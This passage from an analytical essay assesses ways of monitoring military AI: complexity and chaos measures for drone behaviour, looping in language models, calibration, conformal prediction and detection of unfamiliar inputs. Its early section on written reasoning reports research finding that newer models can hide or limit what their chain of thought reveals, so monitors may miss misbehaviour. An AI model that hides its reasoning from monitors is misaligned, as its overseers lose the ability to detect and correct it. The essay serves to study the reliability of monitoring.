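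The same paper distinguishes the answer the model will choose from the correct answer, which a display could easily confuse. It also tests whether a probe can predict a correct final answer while a model is still working on a mathematics problem. An AI operator would want that kind of reading, but a probe can learn to give it from mathematics problems because their answers are known, and most battlefield judgements have no known answers to learn from.

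### Written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called the chain of thought, is the easiest internal signal to read because it requires no formula or access to activations. The image classifiers in drones don't produce a chain of thought, so displaying it would mainly help with language models in command systems.

A model can write ten thousand words of reasoning on a hard problem, which would take a person about forty minutes to read. Developers therefore usually have another AI model review the reasoning and the actions and raise an alarm if something looks wrong. The operator would then be relying on a second model that may not be trustworthy either.

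The text also doesn't reliably describe how the model reached its answer. Chen and colleagues built their dashboard partly because language models often give convincing but false explanations of how they work. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) still thought written reasoning was worth monitoring for signs that a model intends to misbehave. They accepted that some misbehaviour would go unnoticed, and warned that the way developers build later models could make those signs disappear.

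The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, has since found that the signal is becoming less dependable. In its December 2026 post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, it reported that newer models can solve harder problems without writing out the steps, and have more control over what their written reasoning reveals when told to limit it. In the accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) concluded that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

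## Measuring whether behaviour is too simple, too chaotic or in between

Feldman and colleagues want the operator of an AI system to look for behaviour that is neither too simple nor chaotic, but they do not explain how to measure it. Information theory and physics offer several measures, and the same behaviour can count as orderly by one measure and random by another.

To compare them, suppose a drone picks one of four manoeuvres every second: climb, dive, turn left or turn right. Software logs the choices and converts the log into a number for the display.

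### Entropy

Entropy measures how unpredictable the next manoeuvre is to someone who knows only how often the drone picks each one:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of the time the drone picks manoeuvre $i$. If the drone always climbs, the entropy is 0 bits. If it picks evenly at random among the four manoeuvres, the entropy is 2 bits, because identifying one of four options takes two yes-or-no questions. If it climbs 70% of the time and picks each of the others 10% of the time, the entropy is 1.36 bits.

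Entropy estimated from a short log tends to be too low. A drone that chooses evenly at random among four manoeuvres has a true entropy of 2 bits, but estimates from ten choices average about 1.8 bits, because some manoeuvres occur more often than others by chance. A longer log gives a better estimate but delays the warning.

Entropy also doesn't depend on the order of actions. A drone that strictly alternates between left and right has an entropy of 1 bit, the same as one that chooses between them by coin flip. Yet anyone who watched the alternating drone for a few seconds could predict its next move.

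### Order in time

The entropy rate corrects for this. It is the uncertainty that remains about the next move when the observer knows all the moves before it:

$$h = \lim_{n \to \infty} H(X_n \mid X_1, \dots, X_{n-1})$$

$X_n$ is the $n$th move. The alternating drone has an entropy rate of zero, and the coin-flipping drone has a rate of 1 bit per move.

Estimating an entropy rate directly takes a lot of data. Lempel-Ziv complexity, which Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv proposed in 1976, is easier to compute from a single log. The software reads the log from the beginning and cuts it into phrases. Each phrase continues for as long as the software could have copied it from earlier in the log, plus one more move, and the last phrase stops where the log stops. The complexity is the number of phrases. Sixteen seconds of strict alternation gives only three, because everything after the first two moves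 repeats them:

L | R | LRLRLRLRLRLRLR

A less regular log with the same eight lefts and eight rights gives six:

L | R | RL | LLR | LRRLR | RRLL

Both measures increase as a drone's behaviour becomes more random, so an operator using them would need a lower limit to catch rigid behaviour and an upper limit to catch erratic behaviour.

### A score that is zero at both extremes

López-Ruiz, Mancini and Calbet, in *A Statistical Measure of Complexity*, designed a score that falls at both ends. They began with two systems that physicists treat as simple: a perfect crystal, which is completely ordered, and an ideal gas, which is completely disordered. Entropy is lowest for the crystal and highest for the gas, so it cannot measure complexity by itself. They multiplied it by the "disequilibrium", which is the distance from an even distribution:

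$$C = \frac{H}{\log_2 N} \times D, \qquad D = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(p_i - \frac{1}{N}\right)^2$$

Dividing by $\log_2 N$, where $N$ is the number of options, puts the entropy on a scale from 0 to 1. For the drone that climbs 70% of the time, the normalized entropy is 1.36 / 2 = 0.68. The disequilibrium is 0.45² + 3 × 0.15² = 0.27, so the score is about 0.18.

| What the drone does | Entropy (bits) | Entropy rate (bits per move) | López-Ruiz score |
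|---|---|---|---|
| Always climbs | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alternates between left and right | 1 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Repeats all four manoeuvres in a fixed cycle | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Picks at random: climb 70%, the others 10% each | 1.36 | 1.36 | 0.18 |
| Picks evenly at random | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The López-Ruiz score most closely matches Feldman and colleagues' idea, because it is zero for both the frozen drone and the random one. But it is also zero for the fixed cycle, because it depends only on how often each manoeuvre occurs.

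A middling score is also ambiguous. With four manoeuvres, a drone that climbs 95% of the time and splits the rest evenly among the other three scores about 0.12, and so does one that climbs 58% of the time and splits the rest the same way. An operator would also need to see the entropy, which is 0.37 bits for the first drone and 1.65 bits for the second, to know whether the behaviour was close to rigid or close to random. The highest possible score is about 0.21, for a drone that picks one manoeuvre about 81% of the time and splits the rest evenly. The 81% figure comes from the formula, and there is no reason to think it is the best way to fly.

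López-Ruiz and colleagues stress that complexity depends on the scale of observation. A computer chip looks intricate under a microscope but simple from a distance, where only the case and pins are visible. The software could distinguish the fixed cycle from random choice by counting short sequences of manoeuvres instead of single ones, but this takes far more data. When López-Ruiz and colleagues tested their measure on simple equations, they used strings of twelve binary symbols, which have 4,096 possible values, and ran the equations for about 4.2 million steps. Sequences of six manoeuvres, each chosen from four, also have 4,096 possible values. At one manoeuvre per second, a drone would need seven weeks to produce a log as long as those runs.

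### Gaps that grow

In mathematics, chaos is different from randomness. A chaotic system can follow fixed rules exactly, but tiny differences in its starting point grow until the outcomes have nothing to do with each other. The Lyapunov exponent measures how fast the gap grows:

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{n} \ln \frac{d_n}{d_0}$$

Here $d_0$ is the gap at the start and $d_n$ is the gap after $n$ steps. Suppose two simulated flights start 0.001 km apart and are 0.064 km apart after six steps. The gap has grown by a factor of 64, so the exponent is ln(64) / 6, or about 0.69 per step, which is equivalent to the gap doubling at every step. A negative exponent means the gap shrinks.

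Chaotic motion must stay within bounds as well as have a positive exponent, so two drones that fly off in different directions are not chaotic. Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, therefore calculated an exponent for each dimension of the system and called the system chaotic if the largest exponent was positive but the sum was negative. They nudged a simulated robot by 0.0001 units and followed it for 1,000 steps, shrinking the gap between the nudged and original paths every ten steps to keep it small. They repeated this from 20 starting positions.

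A real drone flies only one path, so its software has no second path to compare it with. The software could simulate one, but the reading would be no more accurate than the simulator. It could also run a second copy of the model on a slightly altered image, which tests the response at a single step.

Measuring each step separately can overstate how chaotic a system is. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) relies on the rule that the largest Lyapunov exponent cannot exceed the average logarithm of the greatest stretch at each step. The exponent can be much lower than that average. Suppose a system alternates between two steps. The first doubles any horizontal gap between two states and quarters any vertical gap, and the second quarters the horizontal gap and doubles the vertical one. A monitor that checks each step separately finds a doubling every time and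 reports the logarithm of 2, about 0.69. But both gaps halve over the two steps, so the true exponent is about −0.35 per step.

For language models, *Limited Reasoning Space* (2026) proposes a cheap estimate based on attention entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its attention over the text so far:

$$\hat{\lambda}_t = \beta + \alpha \bar{H}_t$$

$\bar{H}_t$ is the average attention entropy at step $t$, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants for the model. The formula approximates a curve with a straight line near the model's usual operating point, so it is likely to be least accurate when the model behaves unusually, which is when an operator would most need it.

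### Order and chaos inside networks

Research on untrained networks gives some theoretical support to the idea that healthy behaviour lies between too simple and too chaotic. In *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016) analysed deep networks with random weights and found a transition between order and chaos. In the ordered regime, different inputs become more alike from layer to layer, while in the chaotic regime, almost identical inputs become less alike. How widely the random weights vary determines the regime.

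Schoenholz and colleagues then worked out how far a signal can travel, in *Deep Information Propagation* (2016). In the ordered regime, the difference between two inputs shrinks roughly as

$$d_l \propto e^{-l/\xi}$$

where $l$ is the number of layers and $\xi$ is a "depth scale". If $\xi$ is five layers, less than 1% of the difference is left after 25 layers, and the network can hardly tell the inputs apart. At the boundary between order and chaos, $\xi$ becomes infinite, so information about the input can pass through any number of layers. Very deep networks should therefore be trainable if their initial weights put them close enough to the boundary.

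This result is about whether a network can be trained. It does not show that a trained network near the boundary gives better answers than one further away, and engineers cannot use it to judge a finished model in the field.

Trained models can also be quite sensitive to small disturbances. In *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, Farid (2026) measured how layers of the Pythia language models stretch these disturbances. Training made each layer stretch them more, but consecutive layers became less aligned in the directions they stretched. An alarm based on single layers would therefore overstate the sensitivity of the whole network, as in the example of the sideways and vertical gaps.

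Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, slightly altered the numbers that represent a prompt and followed a language model's hidden states as it wrote. Nearby paths separated in sudden jumps but stayed within bounds, which they take as a mark of chaos. The model's self-attention and feed-forward network amplified the disturbances, while normalization and residual connections counteracted them. If language models that write fluent text do this routinely, a positive Lyapunov exponent is not by itself a sign of failure. Jaca and colleagues also describe work by Zhang and colleagues, who argue that performance is best at an intermediate level of complexity and worsens on either side.

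At the simple extreme, units in a network can become inactive. In 2023, Sokar and colleagues studied AI agents learning to play Atari games. They classed a unit as dormant when its average activation was no more than a small fraction of its layer's average. The share of dormant units grew during training, and this limited the agents' ability to keep learning. An operator's display could count inactive units with little computation, and a sudden rise might mean that a camera had gone blank. But many units are inactive in healthy networks, so operators would need a record of the normal level to interpret the count. The agents in the study were also still learning, whereas a weapon's model normally has fixed weights.

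### Skilled control with chaotic movements

Researchers can test this more directly on control policies, because they can measure both how chaotic a policy is and how well it performs. A policy is the part of an AI system that turns observations into actions. Reinforcement learning trains the policy by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible.

Young and Pugeault trained policies with three algorithms on seven simulated tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to making a two-legged robot run. In the three simplest tasks, two of the algorithms produced stable motion and the third, Dreamer V3, produced mildly chaotic motion. In the four harder tasks, all three algorithms produced chaotic motion. The largest exponent was zero without control, so the chaos came from the policies.

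Many of these policies still performed very well. Dreamer V3 scored 973 out of a possible 1,000 at keeping the two-legged robot standing. Its exponent was 0.17, which means a small gap doubles about every four steps.

A policy can do well on average and still have bad individual runs, though. Changing the initial angle of the walking robot's torso by 0.0005 degrees led to a visibly different walk after 50 steps, and the total reward varied considerably. Young and Pugeault then added a penalty for divergence to Dreamer V3's training, and the exponent fell in six of the seven tasks. With noisy sensors, the new policies did better than the old ones in four of the six tasks tested and about the same in the other two. Less chaos therefore seems to make a policy more robust, which is a good reason to monitor chaos.

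The same researchers' later work shows why the exponent makes a poor test of competence. In *GIFT* (2026), Young and Pugeault fine-tuned existing policies to follow their own best run more closely. The results for a simulated humanoid learning to walk were as follows, where SAC and PPO are two common training algorithms:

| Policy | Reward (out of 1,000) | Largest Lyapunov exponent |
|---|---|---|
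| SAC | 919.6 | 0.1918 |
| SAC, fine-tuned | 939.7 | 0.0034 |
| PPO | 27.6 | 0.0117 |
| PPO, fine-tuned | 3.7 | 0.0048 |

The two policies that could walk have the highest and lowest exponents, and the two that could not are in between. An operator who chose the policies with intermediate exponents would therefore have chosen the two that failed. The failing robots had presumably fallen over, and a fallen robot is not very sensitive to small disturbances.

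The comparison within the SAC policies gives the criterion more support. Fine-tuning raised their reward by 9% on average across the three humanoid tasks, because the unstable versions sometimes fell. Lowering the exponent can therefore improve a working policy, but a low exponent does not show that a policy works.

The result also depends on which variable is measured. The reward for walking depends only on the height, angle and speed of the torso, so training leaves the rest of the body free to move unpredictably. Similarly, a drone might hold a steady course while making small corrections that differ from flight to flight. An exponent calculated from the movements of its control surfaces might then look chaotic, even though one calculated from its heading would look stable.

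### From repetition to incoherence

Language models offer the clearest example of a healthy middle. A model gives each candidate for the next token a score $s_i$, and the software converts the scores to probabilities using a setting called the temperature, $T$:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}$$

The drone could use the same formula to choose its actions. Suppose that at a temperature of 1 it climbs 70% of the time and picks each of its three other actions 10% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5 it would climb 94% of the time, and the entropy would fall from 1.36 to 0.41 bits. At a temperature of 2 it would climb 47% of the time, and the entropy would be 1.84 bits.

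Text generated at low temperatures tends to get stuck in repetition, and at high temperatures it turns into gibberish. In *States of LLM-generated Texts and Phase Transitions between them*, Mikhaylovskiy (2025) had two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Phi-3-Mini, continue the opening of *Moby-Dick*, generating ten long texts at each temperature. At 0.1, Qwen kept repeating a phrase about devouring a man, a whale and a ship. Both models stopped repeating themselves at a temperature of about 0.8. At 1.0, the text was often readable from sentence to sentence but lacked the overall consistency of human writing.

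Nakaishi, Nishikawa and Hukushima (2024), in *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages*, labelled each word generated by a Pythia model as one of 18 parts of speech, then measured how strongly the labels at two places in the text were correlated. At a temperature of 0.4, the correlation never faded with distance, because the text kept repeating. At 1.6 it faded quickly. Near 1 it faded slowly, following a power law, as it does in human writing, and the model's predictions also matched real text best. The transition appeared only after about 128 training steps, so it seems to come from what the model learns.

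Researchers disagree about how sharp the transition is and where it lies. An earlier study of GPT-2 put it at a temperature of about 0.1. In *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (2024), Arnold and colleagues found two transitions, at about 0.02 and 0.5. The one at 0.5 also appeared in a basic model that picks words by their overall frequency, regardless of context, so they thought "crossover" a better description than "phase transition". *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages* (2026) gives another reason for caution, because its artificial languages had power-law correlations without an apparent critical temperature.

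High-temperature text is random, but not necessarily chaotic in the mathematical sense. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* analyses a loop without random sampling, in which the model's output feeds back into it as a continuous quantity. It proves that at a high enough temperature the loop contracts, meaning nearby states move closer together. Software that used a Lyapunov exponent to detect "too chaotic" behaviour could therefore miss behaviour that was random but not chaotic.

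Farid tested controllers that detect when a model has left the healthy range and steer it back, much as an AI operator would. In GPT-2 and Pythia, coherent text appeared only in a narrow range of temperatures, and for some prompts it appeared at no temperature. One controller raised the temperature whenever GPT-2 fell into a loop. At a starting temperature of 0.3, this cut the share of texts with exact loops from 68% to 6%, but 94% of the texts were still repetitive. Another controller adjusted the temperature continuously using measures of repetition and surprise. It reached the healthy range from any starting point, but produced coherent text only 21–83% of the time, compared with 82% for the best fixed temperature. Farid's explanation is that the repetition is in the text the model has already written, which changing the temperature does not remove.

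In the experiment, the first controller nearly eliminated the symptom it was measuring without fixing the problem. An operator who adjusted a model until its complexity looked normal on the display could do the same.

### Loops as a sign of difficulty

Repetition can still be informative. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave problems from a US high-school mathematics contest to models that write out their reasoning. They counted an answer as looping if a 30-token sequence appeared in it at least 20 times. At a temperature of zero, a small Qwen model looped in 76% of its answers and a large one in 37%. Another small model, OpenThinker-3 1.5B, looped on 51% of the hardest problems and 13% of the easiest.

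For that model, overly simple behaviour was a sign that a problem was too hard for it. Pipis and colleagues suggest a mechanism. When a model cannot distinguish the right next step from many others, training leads it to spread the right step's probability over all of them. An easy but useless step, such as restating a known fact, keeps its full probability. Suppose the right step should have a probability of 70% and restating a fact 30%. If the model cannot distinguish the right step from nine others, each of the ten gets 7%, and a model that always picks the most likely step keeps restating the fact.

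Raising the temperature removes most loops but does not correct the errors in what the model learned, and its answers are still longer than necessary. Providers usually recommend temperatures between 0.6 and 1, partly to avoid loops, according to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026). At the settings people use, therefore, many of the loops that would warn of these errors no longer appear.

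Other forms of repetition are harder to detect. In one example from Pipis and colleagues, a model made a mistake, reached a contradiction, started again and made the same mistake several times. Farid found that a small reasoning model at low temperature kept rethinking the same step until it reached its length limit, but it never entered an exact loop, so a detector of exact repeats would miss it.

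### Why the middle can still be wrong

The measures based on counting can't show whether a model's outputs are correct. Suppose a targeting model labels every vehicle correctly as "friendly" or "hostile", and someone then swaps the two labels throughout its log. Every label is now wrong, but the entropy, entropy rate, Lempel-Ziv complexity and López-Ruiz score stay the same because they depend only on the frequencies and order of the labels, not their meaning. The Lyapunov exponent has the same limitation, since it is calculated only from distances between paths and doesn't take into account where the drone was supposed to go.

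Because simple behaviour is right in a simple situation, any acceptable range has to be relative to a baseline from the same conditions, for example:

$$z = \frac{x - \mu_c}{\sigma_c}$$

The score $z = (x - \mu_c)/\sigma_c$ compares the current reading $x$ with past readings in condition $c$, which have average $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$. Suppose the drone's entropy averages 0.3 bits in transit, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and 1.4 bits in pursuit, with a standard deviation of 0.2. A reading of 1.36 bits is then normal in pursuit ($z = -0.2$) but very unusual in transit ($z = 10.6$).

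To choose the right baseline, the software must identify which condition applies. If it takes the condition from the model under watch and that model mistakes a fishing boat for a target, the software will switch to the pursuit baseline and the model's behaviour will look normal. The condition should come from an independent source, such as the mission plan or another sensor. There is no baseline for a situation nobody has recorded, so an operator would need other signals, such as tests for unfamiliar inputs.

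A defender of the criterion could reply that complexity is only meant as a screening signal. An operator could use an unusual complexity score to decide which of several models to examine more closely, just as a doctor treats a raised temperature as a reason to examine a patient further, even though it doesn't identify the disease.

This reply is reasonable, and the results on looping support it. If half of the problems were hard and half easy, a loop from OpenThinker-3 1.5B would mean an 80% chance that the problem was hard. But if only one problem in ten were hard, that chance would be 30%, so the value of a loop as a screening signal depends on how common hard problems are. The absence of a loop would not be very reassuring either, since the model did not loop on 49% of the hard problems.

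The reply also means that the operator may use the score only as a screening signal, which justifies a closer look or a comparison with another model but does not establish that a model is fit to use force. Feldman and colleagues sometimes go further, proposing that the AI should immediately disengage from combat if the same anomaly appears in the neural behaviour of a significant portion of the models. That may be a sensible precaution when disengaging is safe, but it requires a far more reliable signal than any of the results above provide.

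### What an enemy can predict

Predictability also matters because an enemy can exploit it. Suppose the drone has to dodge an interceptor and its four manoeuvres are equally good. If it always climbs, an enemy who has noticed this can aim above it every time. The enemy's best guess is right 70% of the time if the drone climbs 70% of the time, but only 25% of the time if it picks evenly at random.

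The alternating drone is as vulnerable as the one that always climbs, even though its entropy is 1 bit. The entropy rate is the better measure for this purpose because it accounts for what the enemy can learn from earlier moves.

Here the criterion conflicts with good tactics. The dodging drone's best policy is to choose among its options with equal probability, but that policy has a López-Ruiz score of zero, so a display built on the score would flag it as a failure. Feldman and colleagues described the underlying tension in 2019, writing that a system must predictably do the right thing in ethically difficult conditions but also respond dynamically to unpredictable ones.

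Measuring different kinds of behaviour separately could ease the conflict. A drone's evasive manoeuvres should be hard to predict, but its choice of targets should be predictable. With a single score for all its behaviour, operators could mistake erratic target selection for healthy variety in its manoeuvres.

Chaos is the wrong kind of unpredictability because an enemy can exploit it. Young and Pugeault argue that an attacker could repeatedly inject small disturbances that push a chaotic policy onto its worst paths. If a drone's path depends on tiny changes in its sensor readings, an enemy could steer it by causing those changes. Choosing at random from safe options also makes a drone unpredictable, but gives the enemy little to exploit.

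### Tests with simulated drone crews

The closest military evidence that behaviour between too simple and too chaotic is healthy comes from experiments funded by the US Office of Naval Research. *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* (Demir, McNeese and Cooke, 2019) summarizes three of them. In each, a navigator, a pilot and a photographer communicated by text message to photograph targets from a simulated drone.

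One experiment compared 30 crews over five 40-minute missions. In ten crews the pilot was a computer program, in ten it was a randomly chosen participant, and in ten it was a trained experimenter who followed a script for coordinating with the others. The researchers recorded which crew members sent a message in each minute, and then calculated the "determinism" of the pattern:

$$\text{DET} = \frac{\sum_{l \ge l_{\min}} l\,P(l)}{\sum_{l \ge 1} l\,P(l)}$$

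To calculate determinism, software plots a point for every pair of moments at which the crew was in the same state. When a sequence of states repeats, the points form a diagonal line, and $P(l)$ is the frequency of lines of length $l$. Determinism is the percentage of points that belong to lines of at least a minimum length. It is 0% if no sequence repeats and 100% if the pattern repeats perfectly.

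Crews with the computer pilot were rigid, crews with the random participant were unstable, and crews with the trained experimenter were in between and performed best. One example crew of each kind had determinism of 52%, 34% and 47%, respectively. *Team coordination and effectiveness in human autonomy teaming* (2019), which compares the same three kinds of crew, also links the best performance and situation awareness to coordination that is neither rigid nor unstable.

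This looks like the pattern Feldman and colleagues have in mind, but the experiment does not show that moderate determinism caused the success. The trained pilots asked for the right information at the right time, which would help any crew, and their moderate score may be a by-product of that skill. The good example and the rigid one differ by only five percentage points. In another experiment, a crew that did well had a determinism of 48% and one that did poorly had 54%. An operator would struggle to act on such small differences during a mission.

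Later work extends the approach. In *Dynamical Measurement of Team Resilience*, Grimm, Gorman and colleagues correlated crews' performance with measures of how they adapted to failures. *Evaluating sociotechnical dynamics in a simulated remotely-piloted aircraft system* describes using entropy to track how a system reorganizes when its operators or technology change. It covers the vehicle and its controls as well as the crew's messages, so it is closer to what someone operating an AI system would watch.

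The determinism results describe how people and a pilot exchange messages, so they do not show that an AI model whose complexity falls within a certain range is competent at a military task such as selecting a target or steering a weapon. To establish such a link, researchers would have to record a model's behaviour in many realistic missions, including some in which it fails, and check whether the complexity score separates the failures from the successes under the same conditions.

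## Scores for how far a single output can be trusted

When a targeting model labels a vehicle "tank", the operator needs a figure for how far to trust that label. Complexity measures can't provide one because they describe a stretch of behaviour, not a single output. Most classifiers already produce such a figure. The network gives every label a score, and the software converts the scores into percentages with the same formula that language models use to choose tokens. The highest percentage is the model's confidence. Designers may want to display it because it takes no extra computation.

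### Why a model's own confidence misleads

The percentages always add up to 100 and cover only the labels the model has learned. They compare those labels with one another and leave no room for "none of these". Imagine a toy classifier that separates tanks from trucks by the length $x$, in metres, of whatever sticks out at the front:

$$p(\text{tank}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(x-2)}}$$

Suppose a classifier identifies tanks by how far something sticks out from the vehicle. It gives a truck with nothing sticking out a 12% probability of being a tank, and a tank with a five-metre barrel 95%. It gives a mobile crane with a 20-metre boom more than 99.9999%, although its training examples included no cranes. *VOLTA* (2026) cites earlier research showing that real networks' confidence can also become arbitrarily high on unfamiliar inputs.

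Confidence can also be wrong on familiar inputs. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that of 100 labels with a confidence of 80%, about 80 are correct. (This is a property of the model's figures, whereas calibrated trust is a property of the person reading them.) To measure the mismatch, engineers sort outputs into bins by confidence and average the gaps:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\big|$$

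ECE is the expected calibration error, $n$ is the number of outputs, and $n_m$ is the number in bin $m$. If a model gets 70 of 100 labels right at 90% confidence and 60 of another 100 right at 60% confidence, the gaps between confidence and accuracy are 20 points and zero, so the ECE is 10 points.

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) reports an ECE of 16.5 points for a 110-layer network that sorted small photographs into 100 categories. A five-layer network with a 1998 design made more mistakes on the same task but had an ECE of only 4.9 points. The paper's explanation is that once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, further training can still reduce the training loss by raising the network's confidence.

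### Calibration and where it breaks down

The usual remedy is temperature scaling, which adjusts the temperature, $T$, in the formula that turns scores into percentages. Engineers choose the $T$ that best fits a set of labelled examples kept out of training. If "tank" scores 3 points more than "truck", the model's confidence is 95% with $T = 1$. Setting $T = 2$ halves the lead to 1.5 points and lowers the confidence to 82%. The label stays the same because dividing every score by the same number does not change their order. In experiments by Guo and colleagues, temperature scaling cut the 110-layer network's ECE from 16.5 points to 1.3.

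The correction works only on average. *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration* (2022) points out that it lowers the confidence of right and wrong answers alike. Even a perfectly calibrated figure can be useless. If 70% of the vehicles in an area are hostile, a model that labels every vehicle hostile with 70% confidence is calibrated, but its figure cannot help anyone pick out the 30% that are not hostile.

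Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that recent image models were underconfident, meaning they were right more often than their confidence implied. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE of one of them, ConvNeXt, from 9.4 points to 1.6 on ordinary photographs. But on severely corrupted images, the same correction raised the ECE of another model, EVA, by 3.4 points. A likely reason is that the correction removed underconfidence that had been offsetting the model's drop in accuracy.

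The closest evidence to a drone's view comes from Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, who tested 16 image models on satellite and aerial pictures. They added simulated cloud, sensor noise or motion blur at five levels of severity. Average accuracy on the four classification datasets fell as follows:

| | Clean images | Severity 3 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud and shadow | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.15 |
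| Sensor noise | 0.84 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Motion blur | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.47 |

Accuracy was predictably low when cloud covered the whole picture, but the models' confidence did not fall with it. At the highest cloud severity, their expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 32 to 82 points, and almost all of them were overconfident. Neither temperature scaling, fitted on 400 clean images, nor averaging five classifiers could counteract this. A third method roughly halved the error under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images. Handing the least confident outputs to a person did not solve the problem either, because many of the wrong outputs had high confidence.

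These results bear on the plan in *War Elephants* to let operators switch between models. The 16 models' calibration rankings on clean images had almost no relation to their rankings under cloud of severity 3 (rank correlation 0.07). Models pretrained on satellite or aerial imagery did no better on clean images than models pretrained on everyday photographs, and became more overconfident when conditions worsened. An operator who switched to the specialist model with the best test results might therefore choose one of the worst models for cloudy conditions.

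### Sets of possible labels

Conformal prediction produces a set of labels that should contain the right one, instead of a single label. Aaron Roth of the University of Pennsylvania explained the method at an Army-sponsored workshop, which is summarized in the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and Justified Confidence* (2023). Given a grainy picture of a small animal, a model may be unable to choose between squirrel, weasel and muskrat, but it can rule out a truck.

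The method works with any classifier. Engineers take labelled examples that the model has not trained on and compute a "nonconformity score" for each, such as one minus the model's confidence in the correct label. They then find a threshold that, for example, 95% of the scores fall below. With 99 examples, this is the 95th score from the bottom. If that score is 0.85, the software will include, for each new input, every label to which the model gives at least 15% confidence.

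If the model rates a picture as 55% tank, 30% truck, 10% bus and 5% car, the set is "tank or truck". If it rates a clearer picture as 92% tank, the set is "tank". A set may suit an operator better than a percentage, since its size shows how uncertain the model is and its labels show which objects the model might be confusing.

The 95% is an average over all inputs. If ambulances make up 4% of the vehicles, the sets could leave out "ambulance" every time one appears and still meet the target. Roth suggested setting separate thresholds for groups that matter, and described an algorithm that handles overlapping groups. The basic guarantee also requires new inputs to come from the same distribution as the labelled examples, so it doesn't carry over to cloudy weather if the threshold was set in clear weather.

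Roth's algorithm can tolerate unexpected changes in the data, because it keeps adjusting its thresholds until the sets contain the right label as often as intended. It needs the right label after each prediction, which is feasible for a web service but much harder in combat, where the true identity of a vehicle may emerge days later or never. Its guarantee also holds only over the long run, so it is little help in the first minutes after conditions change.

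### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution detection addresses the case of the crane. Many detectors use the features in the network's last layer before the labels. A common one, the Mahalanobis distance, measures how far an input's features lie from the nearest class of training examples:

$$d(x) = \min_c\; (e(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(e(x)-\mu_c)$$

Here $e(x)$ is the list of features for input $x$, $\mu_c$ is the average for class $c$, and $\Sigma$ describes how widely the features spread within classes. With one feature and a spread of 1, if tanks average 10 and trucks average 4, an input at 9.5 has a distance of 0.25 and an input at 7 has a distance of 9. The software raises an alarm when the distance exceeds a chosen threshold. Other detectors treat low confidence as a sign that the input is unfamiliar.

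Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that both approaches are misconceived because neither directly identifies inputs from outside the training distribution. Distance detectors find inputs with unusual features, and confidence detectors find inputs that the model cannot easily assign to a class. A network that has learned only to separate cats from dogs may confidently label an airplane as one of them if the airplane has a feature that usually distinguishes the two.

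They demonstrated the problem with a network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks. When they showed it dogs, the distance detector rated a random dog as less familiar than a random image of an airplane, cat or truck only 53.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Training had not required the network to distinguish dogs from cats, so its features for the two overlapped. A network trained on tanks, trucks and aircraft might similarly confuse a bulldozer with a tank because both have tracks.

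Li and colleagues also tested how much a better detector could achieve. They trained a classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, although a real detector could not have the unfamiliar ones in advance. Even this classifier could not fully separate the two kinds in the harder collections. Using only the most informative features improved the distance detector by more than ten percentage points on average, but the best features for one kind of unfamiliar image worked badly for others, so an engineer would need samples of the unfamiliar images in advance to choose the features.

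These detectors can still be worth running, since they catch some unfamiliar inputs. But the satellite study suggests they may miss some harmful corruption. Corruption changed the specialist models' features less than the general models' but removed just as much useful information, so a distance detector would probably have had less to detect in the specialist models. *VOLTA* describes research in which many methods that were better at spotting unfamiliar inputs were worse at separating right from wrong answers on familiar ones. An operator's display might therefore need a separate score for each task.

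### A map of trust

The most developed military proposal for a single score is the trust map that Baugh, Camlic and colleagues describe in *Mapping Trust in AI* (2024). They work at Intuitive Research and Technology Corporation, a company with military customers. Their score runs from 0 to 1, and they interpret 0.95 as 95% confidence that a prediction is trustworthy.

A variational autoencoder, which is a pair of neural networks, first arranges the input images on a plane. One network compresses each image into a small cloud of possible positions, and the other produces a reconstruction of the image from a point in that cloud. Training rewards accurate reconstructions and keeps the clouds close together, so similar images usually end up near each other.

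The software then measures stability, meaning whether the classifier uses the same evidence for similar inputs. It makes a Grad-CAM map of the regions that influenced each output, finds the image's nearest neighbour on the plane and warps one image to line up with the other. It compares the two maps pixel by pixel using Spearman's rank correlation, $\rho$, which is 1 if the pixels have the same order of importance in both maps, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Fisher's transformation stretches this onto an unlimited scale:

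$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}$$

Uncertainty comes from gradients. For each weight $k$ in the network, the software computes how much the output would change if the weight changed slightly, $g_k$, and estimates how uncertain the weight itself is, $\sigma_k^2$. It adds up the contributions:

$$V = \sum_k g_k^2\,\sigma_k^2$$

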